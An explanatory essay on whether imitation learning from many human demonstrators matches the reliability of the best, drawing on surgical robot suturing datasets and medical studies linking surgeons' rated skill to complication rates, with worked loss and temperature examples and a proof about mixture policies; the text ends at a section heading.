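# Does imitating many human demonstrators give the reliability of the best ones?

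## What a system that imitates people learns

Imitation learning trains a computer system to act as people do. The system receives recordings of people at work and learns to do what they did in each situation, without being told which attempts turned out well. Engineers use the method for tasks that are easier to show than to specify, such as driving a car, playing a video game or sewing up a wound. A person whose recorded behaviour serves as training data is called a demonstrator. Large collections need many demonstrators (RoboTurk, a collection of robot-control recordings, drew on 54), and some are more skilled than others. Yet standard methods treat them all as equally good (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022, *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*). It is therefore an open question how reliable a system will be when it learns from a pool, the combined demonstrations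 of several people. It might fail as often as the average demonstrator, as rarely as the best one, or less often than any of them.

### A robot that learns to suture

JIGSAWS is a public collection of recordings in which eight surgeons operate a da Vinci, a surgical robot that copies the hand movements its operator makes at a console. In the suturing task, the surgeon picks up a needle, passes it through artificial tissue from a dot on one side of a cut to a dot on the other, and repeats the pass three times. Each recording contains the positions of the robot's arms, captured thirty times a second, and video from two cameras (Hendricks, Panoff and colleagues, *Exploring the Limitations and Implications of the JIGSAWS Dataset for Robot-Assisted Surgery*, 2024). *Towards Interpretable Motion-level Skill Assessment in Robotic Surgery* (2023) counts 39 suturing recordings and reports that two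 of the surgeons had over 100 hours of experience with surgical robots, two had between 10 and 100, and four had under 10. A surgeon who watched the videos scored each attempt from 6 to 30. Hours of experience predicted these scores poorly. In suturing, the two most experienced surgeons averaged 16.3, the middle two 25.1, and the four least experienced 17.5.

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to suture by itself and has only these recordings. Each recording is a long sequence of pairs, and each pair contains a situation (what the cameras showed and where the arms were) and an action (the movement the surgeon made next). The engineer wants a policy, a rule that maps each situation to an action or to probabilities over actions. The simplest way to get one is behavioural cloning, which trains a neural network on the pairs to predict the surgeon's action from the situation. The engineer then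 connects the trained network to the arms. The network predicts a movement, the arms make it, the cameras supply a new picture, and the network predicts the next movement.

In *SutureBot*, Haworth, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this with a real robot and 1,890 demonstrations of picking up a needle, driving it through a practice pad and tying the knot. Their policies predict a short sequence of movements at a time. In 454 of the demonstrations, the task has already gone wrong at the start. To collect these, the researchers let an early policy run, noted where it commonly failed, and recorded a person recovering from there.

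### Two ways to score a prediction

Training needs a numerical measure of how wrong a prediction is. The choice of measure matters a good deal where surgeons disagree, but little where they all do the same thing.

Suppose a small blood vessel lies in the needle's path. Seven surgeons out of ten steer 3 mm to the left of its centre, and three steer 3 mm to the right. Both routes are safe, but the needle tears the vessel if it comes within 2 mm of the centre.

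The first common objective is cross-entropy, which Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, give as the standard one for behavioural cloning:

L(θ) = − average over recorded pairs (s, a) of log π_θ(a | s)

Here s is the situation, a is the action the demonstrator took, θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, and π_θ(a | s) is the probability the network gave to that action. The penalty is large when the network gave a low probability to the surgeon's actual choice. A network that gives the left route a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of 0.76 per recording, because the penalties for the three surgeons who went right are large. At 0.7 the average is 0.61, the lowest possible. Cross-entropy thus pushes the network towards the frequencies in the data. If each of k demonstrators supplies an equal share of the data,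 the ideal result is their mixture. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) writes this mixture as (1/k) Σ f_i(a | s), the plain average of the probabilities with which each demonstrator i would take action a.

The second objective is squared error. The policy now outputs a single movement, and the penalty is the squared distance between that movement and the demonstrator's, added up over all recorded moments t:

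L(θ) = Σ_t ‖a_t − π_θ(s_t)‖²

The mean minimizes this sum. Seven surgeons at 3 mm left and three at 3 mm right have a mean of 1.2 mm left, which is inside the danger zone, so the robot tears a vessel that all ten surgeons avoided. *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* (Pearce, Rashid and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the same fault with a simulated arcade claw. Every demonstration in the data grabs a toy, but a policy trained on squared error can aim at the gap between two toys.

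Squared error is more reasonable than the example suggests. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) explains that maximum likelihood, the principle behind cross-entropy, reduces to squared error if actions are assumed to scatter evenly around one central value. A single expert who always does a job the same way comes close to meeting that assumption. The fault is also not always visible in practice. Datres and colleagues found few situations with clearly separate options in the standard simulated robot benchmarks, and simple policies that predict one movement remained competitive there. Two of the four models in the suturing experiment used a related measure, absolute error, which is minimized by the median. In the vessel example, the median lies 3 mm to the left, with the majority.

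Movements vary continuously, so one way to apply cross-entropy to them is to divide each direction of movement into bins (Pearce and colleagues used twenty) and have the network give each bin a probability. If the network treats the directions separately, it may combine one surgeon's sideways motion with another's depth. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into an action step by step, avoid this problem and can represent several distinct options at once.

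### Temperature

A network trained on cross-entropy supplies probabilities, and something still has to choose. The obvious procedure is to draw at random in proportion to them, so that the robot goes left seven times in ten. Temperature, written T, alters the odds before the draw. Each probability p becomes p^(1/T), and dividing by the sum of all the results makes them add up to 1 again:

p_i(T) = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

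At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. At T = 0.5 the formula squares each probability, and 0.7 and 0.3 become 0.84 and 0.16. At T = 0.1 the left route has a probability of 0.9998. A temperature above 1 moves the probabilities closer together, and T = 2 gives 0.60 and 0.40. Low-temperature sampling means setting T so low that the model nearly always takes its most probable action. Zhang and colleagues use a somewhat different formula in their proofs, but it has the same limit as T approaches zero.

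Lowering the temperature after training adds no knowledge. If a nerve on the left made the majority's route the wrong one, a robot that chose each route as often as the demonstrators did would fail there seven times in ten, and lowering the temperature would make it fail almost every time. Temperature does nothing for a policy trained on squared error, which has no probabilities to sharpen. As a substitute for continuous actions, Pearce and colleagues generate several candidate actions, estimate where they lie most densely, and pick the candidate with the highest estimated likelihood.

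### Reliability

Reliability is how rarely a surgeon or robot fails across all the cases they handle, including the rare and hard ones. It differs from average quality, which scores how well each case went, so many neat stitches can make up for one torn vessel. It also differs from peak skill, the best someone can do on a good day.

Suppose two surgeons each perform 1,000 operations, 950 of them routine and 50 hard. Each fails in 5 of the routine operations, but the first fails in 2 of the hard ones and the second in 20. Their typical operations are equally good, and an observer on an ordinary day would see no difference. But the first surgeon's overall failure rate is 0.7% and the second's is 2.5%, more than three times as high. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues remark that a weak chess player may play reasonably well until making one serious blunder at a key point.

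The gap between best and worst performance can be large in machines too. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave language models simple questions in families of four related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They got at least one of the four right in every family, but all four right in only 85.8% of families on average. Long tasks widen the gap, since one bad step can spoil the whole task. The best suturing policy that Haworth and colleagues tested picked up the needle in 9 attempts out of 10, drove it through in 8, pulled it free in 4 and tied the knot in 9, but it completed only 3 whole stitches out of 10 without help.

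Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the word "reliability" more broadly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, dividing it into consistency, robustness, predictability and the severity of failures. They object that a success rate cannot distinguish a system that fails on a known set of tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. The objection is fair, because a surgeon who knows which cases go badly can send them to a colleague. But the failure rate is still the natural starting point for comparing a system with its demonstrators, because medical research already compares surgeons by their patients' complication rates.

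Rare cases also have little weight in training. Both objectives add up errors over the recorded situations, so a situation that makes up 0.1% of the recordings contributes about 0.1% of the total. A network can therefore score very well and still have learned almost nothing about the rare situations its failure rate depends on.

### Three things "average" can mean

People often say that a system trained on many demonstrators "averages" them. This can mean three different operations, which affect reliability differently.

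One way to imitate many people is to choose among their behaviours at random. A policy trained with cross-entropy loss does this when it is sampled at temperature 1. Suppose an operation has ten difficult moments and each of ten surgeons always gets a different one wrong. A robot that copies a randomly chosen surgeon at each moment makes one error per operation on average, the same as each surgeon. If the surgeons differ in skill, the robot's error rate is an average of theirs, and Zhang and colleagues prove that under simple assumptions such a mixture cannot outperform its best member. Random choice can also lead a policy that sees only the current image to begin a stitch in one surgeon's manner and continue it in another's. Predicting several movements at a time, as the suturing robot does, makes this less likely.

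A system trained with squared error learns the mean of the surgeons' movements instead. At the blood vessel the mean was worse than every surgeon's movement, but it can also be better than every surgeon's. If all ten aim at the same dot and each typically misses by 1 mm in a random direction, their mean typically misses by about 0.3 mm, because the misses largely cancel. So the mean helps when people attempt the same thing with unsteady hands but does harm when they attempt different things.

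Low-temperature sampling picks the demonstrators' most common choice. If an operation has ten difficult moments and each of ten surgeons errs at a different one, nine of the ten are right at any given moment. A robot that follows the majority then makes no errors, though every surgeon makes one. But if all ten surgeons err at the same moment, the robot errs there every time.

Whether imitating many people gives the reliability of the best therefore depends on which of these operations the system performs, and on how the demonstrators' mistakes fall. A common starting point is that a copy can at best equal its original, and *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021), about a system that learned a shooting game from recorded play, lists this among the drawbacks of behavioural cloning. When there are many originals of unequal skill, it is less clear what equalling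 them would mean, and four views compete:

1. A pool gives average performance, because the system reproduces its demonstrators' blunders about as often as they commit them.
2. A pool can outperform its best member, because good choices tend to coincide while mistakes scatter, and low-temperature sampling lets the common choice prevail.
3. Demonstrators must be weighted by skill, because a system that counts everyone's data equally also absorbs the habits of the weak.
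4. Results must supply the reliability, because demonstrations alone do not teach a system enough about the rare cases in which it fails, and it has to learn from what happened when it acted.

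## How much surgeons differ, and whether skill shows in complication rates

Choosing between these four views matters in practice only if demonstrators differ in how often they fail. If every surgeon had the same complication rate, a robot that copied the average surgeon would be as safe as one that copied the best. Medical researchers have tried to measure these differences, usually by asking surgeons to judge a colleague's recorded operation and then checking how that colleague's patients did.

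### Twenty surgeons in Michigan

The best-known attempt concerns bariatric surgery, which helps people with severe obesity lose weight. In a gastric bypass, the surgeon makes the top of the stomach into a small pouch and joins it to the small intestine, so that food skips the rest of the stomach. In the laparoscopic version, the surgeon operates through small cuts using a camera inside the body, and a colleague who watches the recording can see almost everything the surgeon saw.

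In *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (2013), Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues studied 20 surgeons in a statewide Michigan programme for improving results. Each surgeon submitted one video of a laparoscopic bypass that he or she considered representative. At least 10 other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, gave each video peer ratings from 1 to 5 on several aspects of technique. The researchers then compared these ratings with complication rates from the programme's registry, which covered 10,343 patients, and corrected for how ill each surgeon's patients were (risk adjustment).

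The ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. Complications followed 14.5% of operations by the lowest-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.2% of operations by the highest-rated quarter. The death rate was 0.26% for the lowest-rated quarter and 0.05% for the highest, or about five deaths and one death per 2,000 operations. The lowest-rated quarter also took longer over a bypass (137 minutes against 98) and operated again on more of their patients (3.4% against 1.6%).

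Odds make these results easier to compare with others. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds of a complication are 0.145/0.855 = 0.170 in the lowest-rated quarter and 0.052/0.948 = 0.055 in the highest, which gives an odds ratio of 3.1.

That is a big difference, but it compares two groups of five surgeons, and something other than their ratings may explain it. Length of career is an unlikely explanation, since *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* (Scally, Varban and colleagues, 2016) reports that both groups had practised for 11 years on average. The number of operations they do is a more likely one. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports that the five top-rated surgeons did about 240 bariatric operations a year and the five lowest-rated about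 105. Operating often may make a surgeon more skilful, but it may also mean that the hospital's nurses and anaesthetists have more experience with bariatric patients.

*Surgical Skill and Complication Rates after Bariatric Surgery* (2014), a letter to the journal that had published the study, questions whether the result would hold for other kinds of surgery, since surgeons do the bypass in a fairly standard way.

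### Colon surgery in Illinois

A study from Illinois is relevant to that doubt. *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) later combined it with six others. In the Illinois study, 17 surgeons from 11 hospitals each submitted a video of a laparoscopic operation to remove the right side of the colon. They were free to use different methods, and seven had no formal training in laparoscopy. At least 10 peers and two specialists scored each video.

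Scores ranged from 2.8 to 4.6, nearly as wide a range as in Michigan. After colectomy, the removal of part or all of the colon, the risk-adjusted complication rate was 20.6% for the four lowest-rated surgeons, 18.3% for the middle eight and 15.5% for the five highest-rated. The odds ratio between the lowest and highest groups is 1.4, far below Michigan's 3.1. Their death rates hardly differed, at 3.3% and 3.0%. The complication rate for the lowest group is uncertain because those four surgeons had only 26 colectomies in the registry in total. The researchers had to rely on a statistical model that moves estimates from small samples towards the average.

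The same researchers calculated that the ratings accounted for about 26% of the variation in complication rates. Other surgeons have repeated the figure more loosely. Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026), in *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, write that differences in skill account for more than a quarter of the discrepancy in outcomes. This wording doesn't make clear that the 26% is a share of the differences between 17 surgeons' adjusted rates. It excludes variation in outcomes among patients of the same surgeon, which makes up most of the total.

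One check suggests that technique itself matters. The Illinois researchers separated complications that poor technique could plausibly cause, such as bleeding and reopened wounds, from complications such as pneumonia. The ratings had a correlation of −0.51 with the skill-related complications and −0.20 with the unrelated ones. If the top-rated surgeons merely had healthier patients or better wards, both kinds should have been rarer to a similar degree. But the unrelated complications were also somewhat rarer among top-rated surgeons, and with only 17 surgeons, the difference between the two correlations may be due to chance.

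### What the reviews add

Balvardi and colleagues (2022), in *The association between video-based assessment of intraoperative technical performance and patient outcomes*, found 11 studies comparing video ratings of surgeons' technique with patient outcomes, each with 1 to 34 surgeons. Better technique was associated with fewer complications in six of the seven studies that measured them, fewer reoperations in three of four, and fewer readmissions in only one of four. The reviewers judged five of the eight studies of short-term outcomes to be at high risk of bias, and considered the studies too different to combine into a single estimate.

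Woods and colleagues combined seven studies covering 151 surgeons and 17,932 operations, more than half of them from Birkmeyer's study. The odds of a complication in the highest-rated quarter were 0.37 times those in the lowest-rated quarter (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.66), which means the lowest-rated quarter had 2.7 times the odds. Reoperations showed a similar pattern. Deaths, leaks, infections and readmissions were also less common in the highest-rated quarter, but those differences were not statistically significant.

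The pooled figure for complications probably makes the ratings look slightly more predictive than they are. It draws on six of the seven studies and omits a study of stomach surgery in which the ratings had no significant correlation with the overall complication rate. Some of the other intervals look implausibly narrow. For haemorrhage, two studies gave an odds ratio between 0.65 and 0.68. The statistical method sets the width of the interval by how far the studies disagree, so two studies that agree by chance can produce a narrow one.

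Two of the six studies also provide less evidence about differences between surgeons, because they followed so few. One covered three surgeons and 61 operations for stomach cancer, and the other covered a single surgeon and 46 prostate removals. With one surgeon, an odds ratio can only reflect differences between that person's better and worse operations. One demonstrator's recordings therefore aren't all equally good, and an engineer who picks the best demonstrators and imitates all their recordings will include some of their weaker operations.

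### Where high ratings did not bring better results

*Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) repeated the Michigan design with 25 surgeons. In a sleeve gastrectomy, the surgeon staples the stomach lengthwise and removes most of it, leaving a narrow tube. The operation is technically easier than a bypass. Skill ratings again varied widely, from 2.73 to 4.60. Surgeons with higher ratings had, if anything, higher overall complication rates, but the correlation of 0.21 was indistinguishable from zero.

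Some serious complications were less common among the higher-rated surgeons' patients. Surgeons in the top quarter reoperated on 0.24% of patients, while those in the bottom quarter reoperated on 0.92%, almost four times the rate. The top quarter's patients also had fewer haemorrhages (0.85% against 1.27%) and obstructions (0.13% against 0.30%). An overall complication rate can hide a real effect of skill because it combines these events with many that have little to do with stapling. Reliability depends on how often rare failures happen, so the reoperation rates are more relevant to it than the overall rate, even though fewer than 1% of patients in either group needed a reoperation.

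In the same study, 83% of the top-rated surgeons used buttressing, a strip of material that reinforces the line of staples, while none of the bottom quarter did. But Varban, Thumma and colleagues' *Assessing variation in technique for sleeve gastrectomy based on outcomes of surgeons* (2019), which drew on the same statewide programme, found that buttressing was more common among the surgeons with the most leaks (86% against 40%). These figures don't show whether the strips cause leaks or surgeons use them on riskier stomachs. A policy trained on the top-rated surgeons would learn to use the strips in either case.

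Skill at one operation may also not carry over fully to another. Varban, Greenberg and colleagues compared 20 surgeons' peer ratings on bypass operations with their complication rates in sleeve operations. The rates were 5.7% for the top-rated quarter of surgeons, 6.4% for the middle half and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. The top-rated surgeons did sleeve operations faster but no more safely.

In Illinois, skill did seem to carry over. Surgeons with high scores for a colon operation had fewer complications across all their procedures, 6.9% against 9.4%. Those procedures include colectomies, which made up over a third of the participants' recorded operations, but the researchers report a similar link when they leave colectomies out. The two states may differ because of which surgeons took part. The Michigan surgeons were specialists who did bariatric operations all year, and the sleeve is easy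 enough that all of them may have been good at it. The Illinois group ranged from colorectal specialists to general surgeons without laparoscopic training, so their general competence may have varied more and shown in their videos.

Scally and colleagues followed 3,631 bypass patients for a year and found that the top-rated quarter of surgeons did no better than the bottom quarter on other outcomes. Patients of the top quarter had lost 67.2% of their excess weight and patients of the bottom quarter 68.5%, which is no real difference. Sleep apnoea and high blood pressure cleared up about equally often in both groups. Diabetes cleared up in 72.8% of the top-rated surgeons' diabetic patients and in 78.8% of the lowest-rated surgeons'. Chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large, but the researchers compared several outcomes, and one of them may well stand out by accident.

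Varban and colleagues then ranked 30 sleeve surgeons by results instead of ratings, once by complications within 30 days and once by their patients' weight loss after a year. Complication rates ranged from 0 to 4.32%, and the average loss of excess weight ranged from 45.3% to 65.3%. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.06, so a surgeon's complication ranking did not help predict how much weight the patients would lose.

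Robotic surgery is closer to what an engineer might train a machine to do. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* (Wang, Wilder and colleagues, 2024) compared ten surgeons who used a robot to remove kidney tumours. When a surgeon's skill rating was one point higher, the rate of tumour left at the edge of the cut was 8.2 percentage points lower, and the readmission rate was 5.7 percentage points lower. However, the rate of clamping the kidney's blood supply for over 30 minutes, which surgeons try to avoid, was 9.4 percentage points higher. The researchers suspect that the best surgeons receive the hardest tumours. If so, risk adjustment did not fully correct for difficulty, and the same flaw could hide part of the benefit of skill in other studies.

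Favazza and colleagues examined 164 complex robotic operations on the stomach, oesophagus, pancreas and liver. Expert raters scored each video on a scale from 5 to 25, and the scores did not predict complications. Two features of the study weaken this result somewhat. The scores averaged 19.9 with a standard deviation of only 0.86, so there was almost no poor technique to compare with good. The researchers also held the length of the operation constant, although skilled surgeons tend to work faster. If poor technique does harm partly by prolonging an operation, this adjustment removes some of the effect they were looking for. The odds of complications rose by about half with each extra hour of surgery.

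### Cancers years later

Some surgical failures take years to appear. *Surgical Technical Skill and Long-Term Survival After Surgery for Colon Cancer* (Stenger, 2020) reports a study in which Brajcich and colleagues recruited 15 surgeons from the Illinois programme and followed 609 of their colon cancer patients. Five years after the operation, 79% of patients whose surgeons rated in the top third for technical skill were alive, compared with 55% for the middle third and 60% for the lowest. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate in the top group was 31% of that in the lowest.

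Complications can't explain the whole survival gap, because it remained when the researchers left out deaths in the first 90 days. Skilled surgeons may remove tumours more completely, but survival did not rise steadily with skill, since the middle group did no better than the lowest before adjustment. *Colon cancer surgery performed by highly skilled surgeons improves long-term survival* (The Cancer Letter, 2020) reports that the five top-rated surgeons had done more than twice as many operations as the others. Brajcich and colleagues mention volume and adherence to treatment guidelines as possible explanations, and a threefold difference in deaths is probably too large to come from technical skill alone.

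Evidence from colonoscopy is much stronger. During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their screening examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. It measures attention more than dexterity, and it is based on many examinations, while a surgeon's peer rating is based on one video.

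Corley, Jensen and colleagues (2014), in *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, studied 314,872 colonoscopies by 136 gastroenterologists in a single Californian health organisation. The doctors' adenoma detection rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. The researchers divided the doctors into fifths by detection rate and counted colorectal cancers that appeared between six months and ten years after an examination. From the lowest fifth to the highest, there were 9.8, 8.6, 8.0, 7.0 and 4.8 such cancers per 10,000 patient-years. Compared with patients of the lowest fifth, patients of the highest had an adjusted hazard ratio of 0.52 for any such cancer and 0.38 for a fatal one. Differences between institutions are a less likely explanation here than in the surgical studies because all the doctors worked for one organisation, though its 17 medical centres were not identical.

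Larger studies show the same pattern. The ASCO Post's *Physician Adenoma Detection Rates and Risk of Postcolonoscopy Colorectal Cancer* describes a study of 735,396 patients and 383 doctors in which higher detection rates went with fewer later cancers and fewer deaths. GI & Hepatology News' *Late post-colonoscopy cancers tied to detection rate* covers an analysis of more than 420,000 Dutch colonoscopies, presented in 2026, in which patients of doctors outside the top group had two to three times the risk of a cancer more than four years later.

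All of these studies compare different doctors, who may differ in many ways, but a Polish study looked at doctors whose detection rates changed. According to Healio (2025), patients had fewer cancers when their doctor's rate had started below 26% and then risen, while improvement from a higher starting rate made no difference. This evidence is observational, but it supports the idea that the doctor's performance itself prevents cancers. It also suggests that improvement stops helping above a certain rate, although Corley and colleagues saw the risk fall steadily across the whole range. If there is such a limit, a system would gain a good deal by not copying the weakest doctors, but little by copying only the very best.

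### The surgeon and the hospital

Complications may depend on the anaesthetists, nurses and hospital rules as well as the surgeon, and may arise days after the operation. In *Variation in outcomes after metabolic bariatric surgery*, Bruinsma, Nienhuijs and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the surgeon's effect from the hospital's, using data from a compulsory Dutch registry on 30,610 patients, 144 surgeons and 19 hospitals. The study did not rate surgeons' skill, but it also did not rely on surgeons who volunteered or chose their own videos.

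The main measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in an outcome that is due to differences between groups. For severe complications it was 1.2% for surgeons and 2.7% for hospitals. The other 96% or so was variation among patients who had the same surgeon in the same hospital, and much of that is luck.

The 1.2% can be consistent with the Michigan result, where complications were nearly three times as common in one group of surgeons as in another. A small share of variation can reflect a sizeable difference in risk, because each patient either has a complication or doesn't, and even a large difference in probability leaves most individual results to chance. Converting the 1.2% into an odds ratio makes the two results comparable.

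The Dutch researchers worked with the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, the standard value for the variation between individual patients is π²/3, or 3.29. The surgeons' and hospitals' shares come to 3.9% together, so 3.29 is the remaining 96.1% of the total:

total variance = 3.29 / 0.961 = 3.42

surgeon variance = 0.012 × 3.42 = 0.041

surgeon standard deviation = √0.041 = 0.203

If surgeons' log-odds of a severe complication follow a normal curve, the worst quarter of surgeons averages 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the best quarter 1.27 below it. With a standard deviation of 0.203, the gap is 2.54 × 0.203 = 0.515, so the odds of a severe complication are about 1.7 times (e^0.515) as high in the worst quarter as in the best. If the typical rate were 3%, that would mean about 38 severe complications per 1,000 patients in the worst quarter and 23 in the best.

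The same calculation works for the other outcomes that Bruinsma and colleagues report:

| Outcome | Surgeon share of variation | Odds ratio, worst to best quarter of surgeons | Hospital share of variation | Odds ratio, worst to best quarter of hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe complication | 1.2% | 1.7 | 2.7% | 2.2 |
| Reoperation | 1.5% | 1.8 | 3.2% | 2.3 |
| Readmission | 0.9% | 1.6 | 6.7% | 3.5 |
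| Stay of three days or more | 0.6% | 1.5 | 15.2% | 7.1 |
| Loss of at least 25% of body weight | 1.1% | 1.6 | 4.5% | 2.7 |

Hospitals matter more than surgeons in every row. They matter most for length of stay, which depends heavily on a hospital's discharge rules, and least for severe complications and reoperations, where one would expect the surgeon's skill to matter.

An odds ratio of 1.7 is still well below Michigan's 3.1. Part of the gap may come from differences between hospitals. Birkmeyer and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients, but if their top-rated surgeons also worked in better hospitals, the Michigan figure includes both effects and should be compared with the Dutch surgeon and hospital effects combined. Adding the Dutch variances for surgeons and hospitals gives an odds ratio of 2.5.

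The gap widens again once we account for the different ways of grouping surgeons. The Dutch calculation groups them by their true tendency to have complications, which nobody can observe directly. Birkmeyer and colleagues grouped them by peer rating, an imperfect guide that makes the groups look more alike than grouping by true tendency would. If ratings tracked Dutch surgeons' results as loosely as they did in Illinois, where they accounted for 26% of the variation between surgeons, the odds ratio between the lowest- and highest-rated quarters would be about 1.3. The actual figure in Illinois was 1.4, so Michigan looks like the exception.

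Chance may partly explain why the study by Birkmeyer and colleagues stands out, since each of its extreme groups had five surgeons. Its methods and setting also differed. It counted complications of all kinds, and its patients had surgery between 2006 and 2012, when standards may have varied more. Dutch guidelines now require every hospital that offers bariatric surgery to have at least two dedicated bariatric surgeons and perform at least 200 of these operations a year, which probably keeps out the least practised surgeons.

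The Dutch figure for surgeons may be too low, because the statistical model separates the effect of the surgeon from that of the hospital by comparing colleagues who work in the same place. If a hospital recruits and trains so well that all its surgeons are skilled, the model attributes their shared skill to the hospital. The real contribution of surgeons to severe complications therefore lies between an odds ratio of 1.7 and one of 2.5, which seems a better working estimate for modern, regulated surgery than 3.1.

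Bruinsma and colleagues discuss a study of colectomies that came to the opposite conclusion, finding that complication rates varied more among surgeons than among hospitals. They point out that a hospital's rate combines the results of several surgeons, so one would expect it to vary less. The surgeons in that study also averaged only about nine patients each, few enough for luck alone to produce a wide spread.

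### What copying everyone would cost

These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much worse average performance is than the best. If a robot reproduced the surgeons' behaviour in proportion to how often it occurred, and so had their average complication rate, it would have a rate of 18.0% in Illinois, against 15.5% for the top-rated quarter. That is 2.5 extra complications per 100 operations, and the odds of a complication are about 1.2 times as high. The odds would be 1.3 times as high on the Dutch figures for surgeons alone, and about 1.8 times as high in Michigan if the average surgeon there lay midway between the extremes on the logarithmic scale. Any of these increases would be worth avoiding in a surgical robot. But even perfect imitation of the best surgeons would leave most complications in place, because the best surgeons have them too. In Illinois, it would have prevented about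 one in seven.

The estimates come from surgeons who were willing to submit a video of their work or who met a national standard. Volunteers may be better than their colleagues, or may be looking for help, and surgeons who choose which video to submit are unlikely to pick an operation that went badly. A less selective training pool could contain much weaker demonstrators, and copying everyone in it would then fall further short of the best surgeons' reliability. The suturing recordings in JIGSAWS had no such entry standard, and half of the surgeons had under 10 hours of robotic experience.

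An engineer who wants to copy only the best surgeons must also decide which outcome to rank them by. Among the 30 sleeve surgeons, choosing the top quarter for either safety or weight loss would not have improved the other outcome. A general label of "expert" hides this choice. The bypass and sleeve results also suggest that the engineer may need to make it again for each operation, even when the operations look alike and the same surgeons do both.

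A recording from the operating theatre shows what the surgeon saw and did there, but not who noticed a fever on the ward that night or how soon the patient went home. Imitation can pass on only the part of a surgeon's reliability that lies in the recorded behaviour. An engineer who picks demonstrators by their complication rates will pick partly by hospital, because in the Dutch data hospitals account for about 70% of the combined between-surgeon and between-hospital variation in severe complications.

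## The view that a pool gives average performance

The estimates of the harm from copying every surgeon assumed that a robot trained on a pool of surgeons would have their average complication rate. As mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues proved (Proposition 1) that if a copy chooses each action as often as its demonstrators did, at least one of them does as well as the copy. This holds even when a network trains on thousands of operations and so has more examples to draw on than any one surgeon.

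### Why the copy cannot beat its best demonstrator

Let f_i(a | s) be the probability that demonstrator i takes action a in situation s, and let f̄(a | s) be the mixture, the plain average of these probabilities over k demonstrators. If the network gives action a the probability q(a | s), its average cross-entropy penalty in situation s is

−Σ_a f̄(a | s) log q(a | s) = H(f̄) + D(f̄ ‖ q)

H(f̄) depends only on how much the demonstrators' choices vary, so training can't change it. D(f̄ ‖ q) measures how far the network's probabilities are from the mixture. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals f̄, so a network that fits the data perfectly reproduces the mixture.

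Now give every action a reward r(s, a), for example 1 for a safe action and 0 for an error. The copy's expected reward in situation s is

Σ_a f̄(a | s) r(s, a) = (1/k) Σ_i Σ_a f_i(a | s) r(s, a)

The right-hand side is the average of the demonstrators' own expected rewards. This holds because expected reward is linear in the probabilities: mixing the probabilities in some proportion mixes the rewards in the same proportion. Averaging over all the situations in which the system will work gives each demonstrator a total score R_i, and the copy's score is

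R(copy) = (1/k) Σ_i R_i ≤ max R_i

An average can't exceed its largest member. The shortfall is also easy to calculate:

max R_i − R(copy) = (1/k) Σ_i (max R_i − R_i)

No term in this sum is negative, so if even one demonstrator scores below the best, the copy does too.

The proof doesn't depend on what kind of mistakes people make or whether they make them in the same places. It holds even with unlimited data and a network that can represent anything, so the result still applies to a bigger model or a longer training run. It does assume that the system draws its actions in proportion to their probabilities, which low-temperature sampling does not do.

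This view also assumes that every demonstrator supplies an equal share of the data in every situation. Unequal shares make little difference if they are the same in every situation, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest member either. But Zhang and colleagues note that if the shares vary with the situation, a copy might do better than any of the demonstrators. Suppose one surgeon errs on 1% of fragile vessels and 10% of scarred ones, a second surgeon does the reverse, and the two kinds of vessel are equally common. Each surgeon errs 5.5% of the time. If each supplies 90% of the recordings of the vessels he or she handles well, the copy errs only 1.9% of the time. Hospitals that send difficult cases to the right specialist would produce this kind of data without trying to.

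### Three surgeons and a decisive step

Suppose three surgeons supply equal amounts of data, and at one decisive step they err 2%, 15% and 15% of the time. A model that copies all three errs (2 + 15 + 15)/3 = 10.7% of the time, over five times as often as the best surgeon.

The copy can do even worse when an operation has several such steps. If there are five, the best surgeon completes 0.98⁵ = 90.4% of operations without an error, and each of the other two completes 0.85⁵ = 44.4%. The average for the three is 59.7%. A copy that randomly picks a surgeon to imitate at each step has a 10.7% chance of error per step, so it completes 0.893⁵ = 56.9% of operations without an error.

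The copy and the surgeons both average 0.53 errors per operation, but the copy spoils more operations because its errors are spread over more of them. A weak surgeon stays weak for the whole operation and sometimes makes two or three errors in it, though the first is enough to spoil it.

A model that remembers its earlier steps can avoid this loss. In the training data, an operation that has gone well so far is more likely to be the best surgeon's. After four clean steps, the probability that the best surgeon is operating rises from 33% to 47%, and the chance of an error at the fifth step falls from 10.7% to 8.9%. A model that predicts each step from the whole operation so far will learn these changing odds. Multiplying its chances of success over the five steps gives 59.7%, exactly the surgeons' average. A recognisable style, such as an unusual grip on the needle, would reveal the surgeon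 sooner but would not change this figure, because Proposition 1 also applies to whole operations and implies that a copy with memory matches the surgeons' average.

### Data counts by volume

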